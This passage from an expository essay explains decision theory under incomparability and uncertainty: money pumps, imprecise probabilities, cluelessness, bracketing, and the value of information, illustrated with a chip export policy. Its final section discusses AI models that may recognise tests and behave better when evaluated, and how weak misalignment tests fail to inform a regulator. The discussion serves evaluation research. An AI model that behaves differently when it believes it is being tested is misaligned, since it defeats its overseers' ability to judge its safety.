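Lottery 2 looks better for each person. Lottery 1 gives Ann and Ben each an even chance of the artist's life and the banker's. Lottery 2 gives them the same chances, but with a better-paid artist's life. According to a premise called Personal Good, a lottery is better overall if it gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Lottery 2 is therefore better overall.

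Comparing the lotteries' possible outcomes points to the opposite conclusion. If two outcomes differ only in whether Ben is a banker or an artist, and those lives are incomparable, then the outcomes should be incomparable too. Tarsney and colleagues call this Incomparability Transmission. They also assume Small Improvements, which holds that some slight improvement to an outcome will leave it incomparable with the others, as the extra $1,000 does here. So neither outcome of Lottery 2 is better than either outcome of Lottery 1. Their remaining main premise, Negative Dominance, is that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Together, these premises imply that Lottery 2 is not better than Lottery 1.

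The premises can't all be true if the two lives are incomparable, so anyone who accepts all of them has to conclude that the lives are comparable. Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument from individual lives to whole populations, where it would also cover conflicts between goods such as total welfare and equality.

The main reply is to reject Negative Dominance. Harvey Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) presents it as a very weak principle, and it does hold in every reasonable theory that ranks all outcomes. But Francis and Gustafsson give a case in which it fails when some outcomes are incomparable. A new employee can have a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, or toss a coin between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The fixed package offers more money and more holiday than the coin toss does on average ($150,000 and 30 days).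 Someone who values money and holiday in proportion to their amounts could sensibly prefer the fixed package to the coin toss without preferring it to either of the other two packages, which Negative Dominance forbids.

The salary case is convincing, and Tarsney and colleagues themselves think that rejecting Negative Dominance is the most natural response for people who believe in incomparability. They suggest replacing it with a weaker principle, which requires that some outcome of the better lottery beat some outcome of the other however one ranks the two lives. Lottery 2 passes this test, because two better-paid artists are better than one artist and one banker if the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, and two bankers are better than one of each if the banker's life is better.

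This reply saves incomparability, but Schoenfield's principle about the boxes implies Negative Dominance. Anyone who rejects Negative Dominance must therefore also give up her principle, and with it the main argument for leaving the dollar behind.

### The money pump

Another argument is that people with incomparable options can trade themselves into a loss. Suppose Clara can't rank a job in law against one in music. She has an offer from a law firm with a $1,000 signing bonus, which isn't enough to make law better than music.

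1. She exchanges the law offer for a music job. Neither is better, so nothing seems wrong with this.
2. She exchanges the music job for the same law job without the bonus, which again seems acceptable.
3. She pays $500 to have the bonus restored, since she prefers the job with it.

Clara now has her original offer but $500 less. Philosophers call this a money pump, because someone could repeat the trades and keep taking her money. If law and music had been exactly equal without the bonus, she would have refused the first trade, since law with the bonus would have been better than music.

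Clara's preferences permit the first two trades but don't require them, so this money pump is weaker than the usual one against circular preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a reason to make every trade. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences.

Johan Gustafsson defends the argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with the premise of separability, which says that what someone may rationally choose at any point depends only on the options still ahead, not on what they turned down earlier. Someone who started with the music job could rationally exchange it for the plain law job, so Clara can too. Her first trade is also permissible. Incomplete preferences therefore allow a series of rational choices that leaves her with less than she could have had, and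 Gustafsson counts this as a defect in the preferences.

One answer is that Clara can plan ahead. If she foresees the later trades, she can keep her first offer, or take the music job and resolve to stay in it. She could also adopt a rule of never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. The rule blocks her second trade, because the plain law job is worse than the offer she gave up. It also violates separability, since she must now refuse an exchange that another musician could accept.

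That seems a minor drawback. Clara's past choices don't make the plain law job any worse, but she can see from them that accepting it would complete a losing series of trades. So the money pump is better evidence that people with incomparable options need to keep track of their decisions than that such options don't exist.

Governments are at particular risk because different people often make successive decisions. Suppose one minister gives up strict export limits, and the inspection agreement that came with them, in favour of licensed sales. A later minister restores the limits, but the other country no longer offers the agreement. Each change might be defensible by itself, but the country has lost the agreement and gained nothing lasting. Ministers would see the problem if they checked each proposal against the options that earlier ministers rejected.

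### What a small bonus can settle

Ministers can apply the small-improvement test to their own near-tie by asking how large a saving would make them prefer one policy. If they consider the two chip policies equal in every other respect, even a slightly cheaper licensing office makes one of them better. If they would stay undecided until the saving reached billions of dollars, the policies were not equal, and a slightly cheaper office doesn't show that either is better. The ministers may still choose the cheaper policy, but they would then be using cost to pick between options they can't rank, much as they might use a coin toss.

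Hare's boxes suggest an exception. Suppose the ministers can't rank security against scientific openness and don't know which policy would favour which good. If they think each policy is equally likely to favour either good, the difference between the goods no longer counts for or against either policy, so a small saving is a good reason to choose the cheaper one.

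## When the evidence supports only a range of probabilities

The small saving was a good reason for the ministers only because they thought each policy equally likely to favour either good. Sometimes the evidence doesn't support even that judgement. An analyst might estimate a 20% to 70% chance that a rival will respond to export limits by building its own chip industry, and see no basis for being more precise.

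An imprecise probability represents this belief as a set of probabilities, each called admissible, which roughly means that the evidence doesn't rule it out. The analyst doesn't treat every figure between 20% and 70% as equally likely to be right, because they would then average to 45%, which is a single number again. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for using a set. Any exact figure would often be arbitrary, and when evidence is thin, many different figures fit it.

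Suppose strict limits give a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe if the rival doesn't build its own industry and a 50% chance if it does, while licensed sales give 60% either way. If the rival has a 20% chance of building, strict limits give a 66% chance overall, which is better than licensed sales. If the rival has a 70% chance of building, they give 56%, which is worse. The break-even point is 50%, which is inside the analyst's range. Improving licensed sales slightly, to 61%, doesn't settle the choice, because they would still be better under some admissible probabilities and worse under others. The policies therefore fail the small-improvement test even though the ministers agree completely about what they value.

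### Rules for choosing with a set of probabilities

The most common rule is maximality, which permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every admissible probability. E-admissibility is stricter and permits an option only if it is best, or tied for best, under at least one admissible probability. Both rules permit both chip policies. The rules can give different results when there is a third option, such as partial limits that cover only the most advanced chips.

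| Option | Rival doesn't build | Rival builds | 20% chance it builds | 50% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 70 | 50 | 66 | 60 | 56 |
| Licensed sales | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Partial limits | 64 | 54 | 62 | 59 | 57 |

Partial limits beat licensed sales if the rival's chance of building is below 40%, and they beat strict limits if it is above 60%. No single alternative is better throughout the range, so maximality permits partial limits. But at every probability in the range at least one alternative is better, so E-admissibility rules partial limits out.

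E-admissibility seems right about this case. If the government tossed a coin between strict limits and licensed sales, its chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 65% if the rival doesn't build and 55% if it does. Either way, that is one percentage point better than partial limits. More generally, under standard assumptions, if an option is never best, some random mixture of the others beats it. Elliott Thornley used this result in an essay that won a 2026 competition (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, questioned whether people with imprecise probabilities have to prefer the mixture.

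Magnus Vinding objected that maximality gives outliers too much influence. If the analyst's range ran from 20% to 49%, strict limits would have the higher expected value throughout, and the government would have to choose them. Extending the range to 51% would make licensed sales permissible too, although strict limits would still have the higher expected value across almost all of it. Vinding explored measures of how strongly the evidence favours an option. One divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' expected values by half the combined width of their ranges. With the original range of 20% to 70%, the expected value of strict limits runs from 56 to 66 and that of licensed sales stays at 60, so the measure is 1/5, or 0.2, in favour of strict limits.

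Clifton worried mainly that the edges of such ranges are too vague for this to help. If the analyst's upper limit were 85% instead of 70%, the midpoint for strict limits would fall to 59.5 and licensed sales would lead. This is a serious problem for Vinding's measure, because the analyst probably can't defend 70% over 85%. Maximality is less sensitive here, since it permits both policies with either limit.

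Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, considers a harsher rule, on which an option is permissible only if no alternative beats it under any admissible probability. That would forbid both strict limits and licensed sales, so the ministers would do wrong whatever they chose. (Other rules judge each option by its worst admissible probability.)

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Cluelessness means having no justified view about which option has the better total consequences. Greaves distinguishes a simple form, which she considers harmless, from a complex form that may not be.

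Her example of the simple form is helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people's journeys by a few seconds, which eventually affects which children are conceived and everything those children go on to do. Over the centuries, these effects will almost certainly outweigh the help itself. The actual effects are very unlikely to cancel out, much as a walker who steps at random forwards and backwards tends to drift away from the start. The walker's typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps.

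The unforeseeable effects do cancel in expectation, however. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The expected value of helping therefore depends only on its foreseeable effects.

This reasoning gives equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. That principle contradicts itself if it is applied without limits. If someone knows only that a book's cover is a single colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of 1/2, while dividing them into ten colours gives it 1/10. Greaves accepts that the principle needs restrictions that nobody has fully worked out, but she thinks it clearly applies to exactly matched stories.

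In complex cluelessness, the reasons to expect good effects don't mirror the reasons to expect bad ones. For example, charity evaluators rate the Against Malaria Foundation highly because the insecticide-treated bednets it distributes prevent young children from dying. Saving children also changes the size of the population, through the children they later have and through the effect of lower child mortality on birth rates. There are reasonable arguments that a larger population would be good, different reasonable arguments that it would be bad, and no agreed way to weigh them. Giving the two conclusions equal probability would be as arbitrary as any other choice.

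Both forms arise in the chip decision. The new rules will change which officials meet and when, and the government can ignore the effects of those changes. But there are specific reasons to think strict limits would slow a rival's AI programme, and others to think they would push the rival to become self-sufficient. These reasons are not symmetrical, so the ministers can't assume that they cancel out.

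Greaves is tentative about what follows. Perhaps each person should settle on a single probability and act on it, in which case these decisions are like any others. If sets of probabilities are appropriate, maximality permits every option the person is clueless about. Greaves thinks this fails to explain why such choices are uncomfortable, since nobody minds picking between two things they know to be equally good.

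### The unawareness argument

Anthony DiGiovanni, who co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*, made a much more sweeping argument in a series of essays in 2025 and restated it in June 2026, in DiGiovanni (2026), *Cluelessness*. It concerns impartial altruists, who want the best total consequences for everyone affected, however distant. "Unawareness" means that they have never thought of some possible outcomes, and that the outcomes they have thought of, such as "misaligned AIs take over", are too loosely described to evaluate precisely. The argument has three premises.

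1. The normative premise is that an impartial altruist needs more than a rule of thumb to justify preferring A to B. The altruist must in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value.
2. The conceptual premise is that someone whose understanding of the consequences is coarse enough has no grounds for expecting the idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it. A and B are then incomparable, and neither a precise estimate nor a "best guess" should force a ranking.
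3. The empirical premise is that people's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions really is that coarse.

DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism gives nobody a justified preference for any action over any other. He supports the empirical premise partly with a model of an AI safety project that does good under some reasonable estimates and harm under others. He also points out that altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good project look bad, and he expects more such discoveries.

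The argument doesn't apply to narrower aims. DiGiovanni accepts that people can compare options when they understand the relevant mechanisms well and have often succeeded at similar tasks. A government can still ask which policy would keep more chips from a rival next year. It can also act on honesty or compassion, which don't depend on adding up all the consequences.

### Objections to the argument

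The most natural objection to the normative premise is that some actions obviously have better consequences than others, so any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni replies that nobody perceives total consequences directly. A belief about the total is only as good as the beliefs about its parts, and there are far too many parts to judge by intuition.

Even if he is right about that, the coin toss between strict limits and licensed sales is a problem for his conclusion. The coin toss has a higher expected value than partial limits under every admissible probability, so someone who accepts imprecise probabilities still seems justified in preferring it. Thornley's essay uses such cases to develop a partial method of choice. The chooser first discards options that are identifiably never best, then picks one that is uniquely best under at least one admissible probability.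 Clifton answered that being uniquely best under one probability is a very weak reason to choose an option. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best under one probability distribution and terrible under another, where it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. His reply weakens Thornley's method, but it doesn't answer the coin toss objection to the claim that no preference is ever justified.

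Elga rejects the conceptual premise and argues that rational people always have precise probabilities. He imagines someone being offered two bets on the same claim, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, so it would be foolish to refuse both. But if someone's probability for the claim ranges from 10% to 80%, each bet has a positive expected value under some probabilities in that range and a negative one under others, so maximality permits refusing both. Someone with a single probability would never refuse both, because the first bet is worth taking below 60% and the second is worth taking above 40%.

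Refusing both bets is worse than accepting both whatever the probability, so the obvious answer is to consider them together. Elga objects that by the time the second bet arrives, the first is over and should make no difference. This is essentially the separability premise behind Clara's money pump, and DiGiovanni finds that premise much less plausible than his own normative premise. He also says he rejects precise estimates because nothing favours one number over many others, not because he is uncomfortable committing to a number.

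Like Clara's trades, Elga's bets are a reason to keep track of past choices, but they don't help the analyst decide which figure between 20% and 70% to use.

Someone could give up precise estimates and still trust a best guess. If the ministers' instinct about which policy is better is right slightly more often than a coin flip would be, Claxton's reasoning suggests following it. DiGiovanni replies that there is no direct evidence that instincts about total consequences are even that reliable. Success at near-term forecasting counts somewhat in their favour, but the possibilities that occur to people may be a biased sample, for instance because people tend to notice the ones they find interesting. He thinks it is unclear how to weigh these points, and using instinct to weigh them would raise the same question of whether that instinct is reliable.

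How convincing this is depends on how far a question is from anything forecasters have a record on. People have answered questions similar to how much chip smuggling there will be next year, but not questions similar to how a policy will affect the next thousand years. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters and experts, for instance, had similar near-term records but disagreed about long-run AI risk.

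A common objection to the empirical premise is that effects nobody has thought of should cancel out in expectation, as the dictator stories do. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether these effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance. Suppose the ministers learn that strict limits have prompted engineers abroad to return home and join the rival's chip makers. They might now suspect that limits have other hidden harms, or they might think that critics have already looked hard for harms, so the undiscovered effects are more likely to be benefits. A defender of precise probabilities would tell the ministers to update and carry on, but the ministers would first need to know which way to update. The objection works for effects with an exact counterpart on the other side, but the engineers' return has none.

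Another objection is that the argument would make everyday decisions impossible, a worry Greaves raises about complex cluelessness in general. Choosing a degree, having children and even giving up caffeine all involve conflicting reasons with no standard way to weigh them. Yet most people manage, and she suggests that someone paralysed by every such choice would have something close to a mental illness. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. Options become incomparable once the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. He thinks comparisons of the total good of the universe are well past that point, while comparisons based on most everyday aims are not.

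That principle is reasonable, but it doesn't mark a clear boundary. A government's estimate of how a rival will respond to chip limits falls in between, because some history is relevant but much of the situation is new. Careful analysts could disagree about whether the evidence is good enough to support a comparison.

### Why not carry on as before?

Another response is that the argument is correct but does not matter. If a person is clueless, no alternative is better than what they already planned to do, and if they are not clueless, their original plan was the best one. Either way, they may as well stick to it.

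Under maximality, people may stick to their original plan, but they may equally do something else. The plan looked best because of an estimate that the argument has undermined, so they no longer have a special reason to favour it. DiGiovanni adds that the practical advice depends on which premise someone rejects. People who trust best guesses about total consequences should include even very speculative considerations in those guesses. People who accept the first two premises but think the third doesn't apply to some cautious steps might save their resources until the situation is clearer. Those who think it is legitimate to ignore whatever they are clueless about should probably favour projects with near-term benefits.

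The wager also leaves out a person's other reasons. Suppose a government is about to impose strict limits to benefit the distant future, and the limits will certainly put thousands of its citizens out of work. If its estimate of the distant benefit turns out to have no basis, the job losses are a reason to reconsider.

The argument has held up well in public debate so far, though the audience was small and not wholly neutral. Aldred and Tremlett received 76 essays for their competition on an online forum for effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The judges, Clifton, DiGiovanni and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, saw promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds, and they withheld a separate prize of up to $50,000.

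### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues develop an approach called bracketing, in which the chooser sets aside the consequences they are clueless about and compares the options on the rest. Bracketing differs from caring less about the future, because someone can be clueless about near effects and well informed about later ones.

They illustrate it with an invented case. A donor can pay for bednets that save a child's life, which has a value of 10, or for a sick child's wish, which has a value of 1. The value for future generations is −100 if the world's resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance of resources running out is 30% if the donor funds the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor funds the nets, since saving lives may increase the population.

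| Donation | Value to the child | Expected value to future generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 | −70 to 5 | −60 to 15 |
| Wish | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The nets' total could be above or below 6, so maximality permits either donation. If we set aside future generations, the nets are better by 10 to 1.

Bracketing has two versions. The bottom-up version considers each person separately, drops everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the results for the rest. The top-down version looks for groups whose combined interests give a clear answer and that can't be enlarged without making the answer unclear. It favours an option that is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one. Both versions favour the bednets, but they disagree about the following case, in which an event could have any probability from 0 to 1.

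| Option | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | Dora 1, Eli 10, Fay 0 | Dora 1, Eli 0, Fay 10 |
| B | Dora 0, Eli 0, Fay 20 | Dora 0, Eli 20, Fay 0 |

A is better for Dora. It is better for Eli only if the event is more than 2/3 likely, and for Fay only if it is less than 1/3 likely, so the answer is unclear for both. Bottom-up bracketing therefore drops Eli and Fay and chooses A. Yet B produces a total of 20 whatever happens, while A produces 11. Top-down bracketing keeps all three people in one group and chooses B. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason.

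*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that shared second place in the competition, defends choosing A. If altruistic reasons come from individual people, the only complaint is the one Dora can make against B on her own behalf. Neither Eli nor Fay can object to A, because the evidence doesn't show that B is better for either of them.

But Eli and Fay could agree in advance to share whatever they receive. Each would then get 10 under B and 5 under A, and both would ask for B. It seems wrong for the choice to depend on whether they had a chance to agree, so top-down bracketing gives the better answer here. Impartial Partially points out that top-down bracketing is also awkward, because it lets a group of one person block an option as effectively as a group containing almost everyone.

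Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Suppose only two people are affected, Gus and Hana, and the event could again have any probability.

| Option | Gus | Hana, if the event happens | Hana, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for Hana, and A is better for Gus, so A ranks above B. B ranks above C for the same reason. But C is better than A for Hana by at least 8 whatever happens, which outweighs Gus's loss of 2, so C ranks above A.

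Kollin and colleagues accept these circles. They treat each ranking as a provisional view about which of two options to choose, and when A, B and C are all available, they permit any of them. A circle could still lead someone through a series of trades to a needless loss. They prevent this by first discarding any plan that at some step is clearly worse in total than another workable plan, then applying bracketing to the rest. This sometimes requires choosing against the original pairwise ranking. They are not confident that this approach is the best one, partly because new information could change which consequences the chooser should set aside.

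### Whether bracketing favours near-term causes

People are usually more clueless about the far future than about the next few years. Kollin and colleagues therefore argue that bracketing favours near-term causes over longtermism, which is roughly the view that the far-future effects of actions matter most.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that any plausible degree of imprecision undermines longtermism. They don't think a reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues, who quote them, reply that this underestimates how often efforts to reduce such risks could backfire. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon.

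These examples show that harm is possible, but a longtermist can still think the benefits are likely to be larger. The disagreement is about whether the evidence supports any such estimate, a question that already came up with the empirical premise.

The near-term conclusion also depends on how one divides up the consequences. In the chip case, suppose that a catastrophe would kill everyone now alive but couldn't happen before 2035, and that chip workers would lose their jobs next year under strict limits. Bracketing by person gives no answer, because the workers care about surviving as well as about their jobs, and it's unclear whether limits make them or anyone else safer. Bracketing by time period sets aside the years after 2035 and favours licensed sales, because they are better for trade until then.

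Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions of space and time may be better units for questions about the distant future, partly because today's choices affect who will exist. Impartial Partially argues that the units should be people, because their welfare is what matters. In his comments on the essay, DiGiovanni leaned towards moments in a person's life. He also doubted that the best-justified versions of bracketing would offer guidance. For example, a donation to the bednet charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, with no clear balance.

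### Bracketing moral views

DiGiovanni has since applied bracketing to moral uncertainty, where a person gives some weight to each of several moral views. Suppose the ministers give 90% of their weight to the view that a policy's value depends only on its total consequences for all time. On that view, strict limits could be anywhere from 10 points worse than licensed sales to 10 points better. The ministers give the remaining 10% to the view that the government should keep its promises to chip buyers, and on that view licensed sales are 5 points better.

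A weighted average doesn't settle the choice, because it puts strict limits anywhere from 9.5 points worse to 8.5 points better. Including the clueless view makes the whole comparison unclear. With bracketing, the ministers set that view aside and follow the other one, which favours licensed sales. They can do this without pretending to know the total consequences or giving those consequences less weight.

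DiGiovanni's version is top-down, so it sets a view aside only if including it would leave no clear answer. Impartial Partially objects that a view that can't rank two options on its own may still influence the result as part of a group, and favors removing such views one at a time. The result can also depend on whether the ministers count a broad moral theory as one view or as several narrower ones.

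Extending bracketing in this way doesn't necessarily favour near-term causes. The ministers might also give a little weight to a view that assigns precise probabilities to the far future. That view ranks the two policies, so they can't set it aside as clueless. If they measure its stakes on the same scale as a broken promise, it could easily determine their choice.

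## What more information is worth when options are close

Officials facing a near-tie often ask for another study. Its value depends on how likely it is to change their choice and how much better the new choice would be. Decision theorists call this the value of information, and the calculation is short for two close options.

The calculation is simplest when the government can assign a single probability to each outcome, as in the original chip example. After shrinkage, strict limits had an expected lead over licensed sales of 2 percentage points in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

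### The value of knowing the truth

The expected value of perfect information is how much better the government would expect to do if it learned the true difference between the policies before choosing. A real study of that difference can be worth at most this amount.

Let D be the true advantage of strict limits over licensed sales. The government's belief about D is a bell curve with mean m, which is zero or more, and standard deviation s.

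1. Without further information, the government chooses strict limits.
2. If it learned that D was positive, it would still choose strict limits, so the information would gain it nothing.
3. If it learned that D was negative, say −7, it would switch to licensed sales and gain 7 points.
4. The value of perfect information is the average of these gains, counting every positive D as a gain of zero.

For a bell curve, that average is:

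value of perfect information = s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s)

Here φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the height at z of the standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Φ(z) is the area under that curve to the left of z, which is the chance that a draw falls below z. To derive the formula, we write D as m + sz, where z follows the standard curve. D is negative when z is below −m/s, and the gain from switching is then −m − sz. We weight this gain by φ(z) and integrate over that region. The first term gives −m·Φ(−m/s), and the second gives s·φ(m/s) because the integral of z·φ(z) up to any point a is −φ(a).

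In the chip example, φ(0.2) is 0.391 and Φ(−0.2) is 0.421, so the value is 3.91 − 0.84, or about 3.1 points. Multiplying the 42% chance that licensed sales are better by their average advantage when they are, 7.3 points, gives the same result. The loss-adjusted rule subtracted these 3.1 points as a penalty for choosing strict limits, while here they are the most the government should give up to avoid that mistake.

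| Expected lead (m) | Standard deviation (s) | Chance the leader is better | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 58% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 84% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 98% | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 58% | 0.15 |

### Fredkin's paradox

The American physicist Edward Fredkin remarked that the more equally attractive two options seem, the harder it is to choose between them, even though the choice matters less. If he was right, people may spend the most time on their least important decisions.

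Fredkin's paradox holds when the true values of the options are close. The last row of the table might describe two designs for the same licence application form. The government knows they will perform almost identically, and learning which is better would gain it only 0.15 points, so it should pick one without studying them further.

The two chip policies also seem almost equally attractive, and the leading one again has a 58% chance of being better. But learning the truth about them is worth 20 times as much, because one could easily turn out to be 10 points better than the other, even though the government expects them to do about equally well.

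For a given standard deviation, information is worth most when the estimates are exactly tied. The formula then gives about 0.4s, or 4 points in the chip example. The value falls as the lead grows, because learning the truth is less likely to change the choice.

### What an imperfect study is worth

A real study would estimate the difference between the chip policies with some error. Suppose its standard error is 10 points. The government's existing belief also has a standard deviation of 10, so it would give the two equal weight. If the study put licensed sales 6 points ahead, the government's new estimate would be halfway between its existing estimate of +2 and the study's −6. That is −2, or 2 points in favour of licensed sales.

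The government would therefore switch only if the study put licensed sales more than 2 points ahead. There is a 39% chance of that, and switching would then gain 5 points on average, so the study is worth about 1.9 points.

The general method replaces s in the formula with s²/√(s² + e²), where e is the study's standard error. This quantity, 7.1 in this case, is the standard deviation of what the government's expected lead will be after the study.

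| Standard error of the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|
| 0 (perfect information) | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 0.3 |

Even a fairly rough study is worth a good deal here, but repeating it adds much less. Two independent studies, each with a standard error of 10, are worth about 2.4 points together, so the second adds less than half a point.

A better comparison of the existing evidence could make new research unnecessary. The direct comparison described earlier gave strict limits a 92% chance of being better. After that comparison, perfect information is worth only about 0.1 points.

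### When to stop

A study is worth commissioning if its value is greater than its cost plus the cost of the delay, all measured in the same unit. Suppose ministers would pay $500 million for one extra point. A study that costs $50 million then costs 0.1 points. Suppose also that buyers stockpile chips while the rules remain unsettled, and that each month of this costs 0.2 points. If the study takes six months, the total cost is 1.3 points and the government should commission it, because it is worth 1.9. If it takes ten months, the total is 2.1 points and the government should choose strict limits now. (If ministers can adopt a policy now and cheaply reverse it later, they may not need to wait for the study.)

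The government should repeat this calculation after each study and decide once no available study is worth its total cost. Suppose the first six-month study puts strict limits 12 points ahead. Their expected lead rises to 7 points and a second study is worth less than 0.1 points, so the government should stop and choose strict limits. But if the first study puts licensed sales 2 points ahead, the updated estimates are exactly tied and a second study is worth 1.6 points, which is more than it costs. If they are still tied after the second study, a third is worth only 1.2 points, which is less than it costs, so the government should stop and choose either policy, even though it still doesn't know which is better.

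A government that considers only the next study can stop researching too early. A small pilot might be worth running as the first stage of a larger project even if it is unlikely to change the choice by itself.

Working out what a study is worth also takes time, and deciding how much time to spend on that could go on forever. The ceiling of 0.4s is usually enough to decide quickly. If s is only half a point, no study can be worth more than 0.2 points, and officials can reject a six-month delay without further calculation.

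### Findings that could not change the choice

Information has no value for a decision if the government would choose the same policy whatever it learned. Suppose an audit of the licensing office could change the gap between the policies by at most 1.5 points. Strict limits would still come out ahead after the result least favorable to them, so the audit has no value for this choice.

The same goes for some very important questions. If the government learned that advanced AI is much harder to control than expected, it might lower its estimate of the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 20 percentage points under both chip policies. It would have good reason to spend more on safety research, but it would have learned nothing about which chip policy is better.

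Information can also be valuable when it wouldn't change the forecast for the current plan. In the earlier table, licensed sales did equally well whether or not the rival built its own chip industry. Strict limits did 10 points better than licensed sales if the rival didn't build and 10 points worse if it did. Suppose the government thinks both are equally likely and plans to choose licensed sales. Learning whether the rival would build wouldn't change the forecast for that plan. But if the government learned that the rival wouldn't build, it would switch to strict limits and gain 10 points. There is an even chance of that, so the information is worth 5 points.

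### Finding informative questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for questions whose answers would most change forecasts of AI risk. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters between 2022 and 2023 about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The participants named events before then that would substantially change their estimates, and the researchers turned these into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of the risk.

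McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that its answer should remove on average. A question scores well only if the event it asks about is reasonably likely and closely related to the risk. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 3%, and a certain event has a 10% chance of happening. The forecaster would raise the estimate to 12% if the event happened and lower it to 2% if it didn't. Using entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, a question about that event would remove only about 7% of the forecaster's uncertainty on average, even though the event would quadruple the estimated risk.

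The best question in the study was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.3%, while the best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). The exact ratio is unreliable because there were only eight forecasters and some of their answers were snap judgements.

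Different people also need different evidence. In a related project, the institute brought together people worried about AI risk and people sceptical of it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups would learn most from largely separate sets of questions. The worried group's top questions tended to concern alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' tended to concern lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful abilities. If a government's advisers are divided in this way, even a good study it pays for might change the minds of only one side.

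More recent work has tried to automate the search. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) used 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. For each question, an AI model read up to ten news articles and proposed a smaller question that events would settle within 30 days. The model's score was how far the market's probability for the original question moved when the answer to the smaller one arrived, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

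Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.016 bits. A moment picked at random would have scored 0.007 on average, and the best moment in hindsight 0.129. Scores correlated strongly with the models' general capability (r = 0.90), so newer models would probably do better.

Small differences in wording had a large effect on a question's score. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model's question, whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, scored 0.135 bits because the market moved when the arrests came. Another question, whether police would both arrest and charge someone, scored 0.002 because the charges came four days later, when the market price already reflected most of the news. Similarly, a government that waits for a rival to open a chip plant might have learned nearly as much when the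 rival ordered the equipment.

McCaslin et al. and Dai et al. both measure how much an answer would change a belief. The chip examples show that this can differ greatly from how much the answer would improve a decision. A government should therefore use these scores to find candidate questions, then check whether any answer would change its policy.

### Tests that may miss what matters

A reassuring test result is worth little if the test would probably have given the same result even if there were a problem. This is a particular concern when testing AI systems for misalignment. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, the AI developer Anthropic argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely in its models, based partly on its own alignment assessment. It acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and a model that recognises a test may behave better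 than usual.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

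Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and will allow its release only if that chance is below 5%. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models, with no false alarms, would be very useful, because if it found nothing, the chance would fall to about 1% and the regulator would allow the release. But if the test catches only 20% of dangerous models, finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 8%. The regulator would block the release with or without this test, so it is worth nothing for this decision.

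The weak test would be more useful to a regulator who accepts risks of up to 20%. That regulator would otherwise release the model, and the test would prevent the release of one in five dangerous models.

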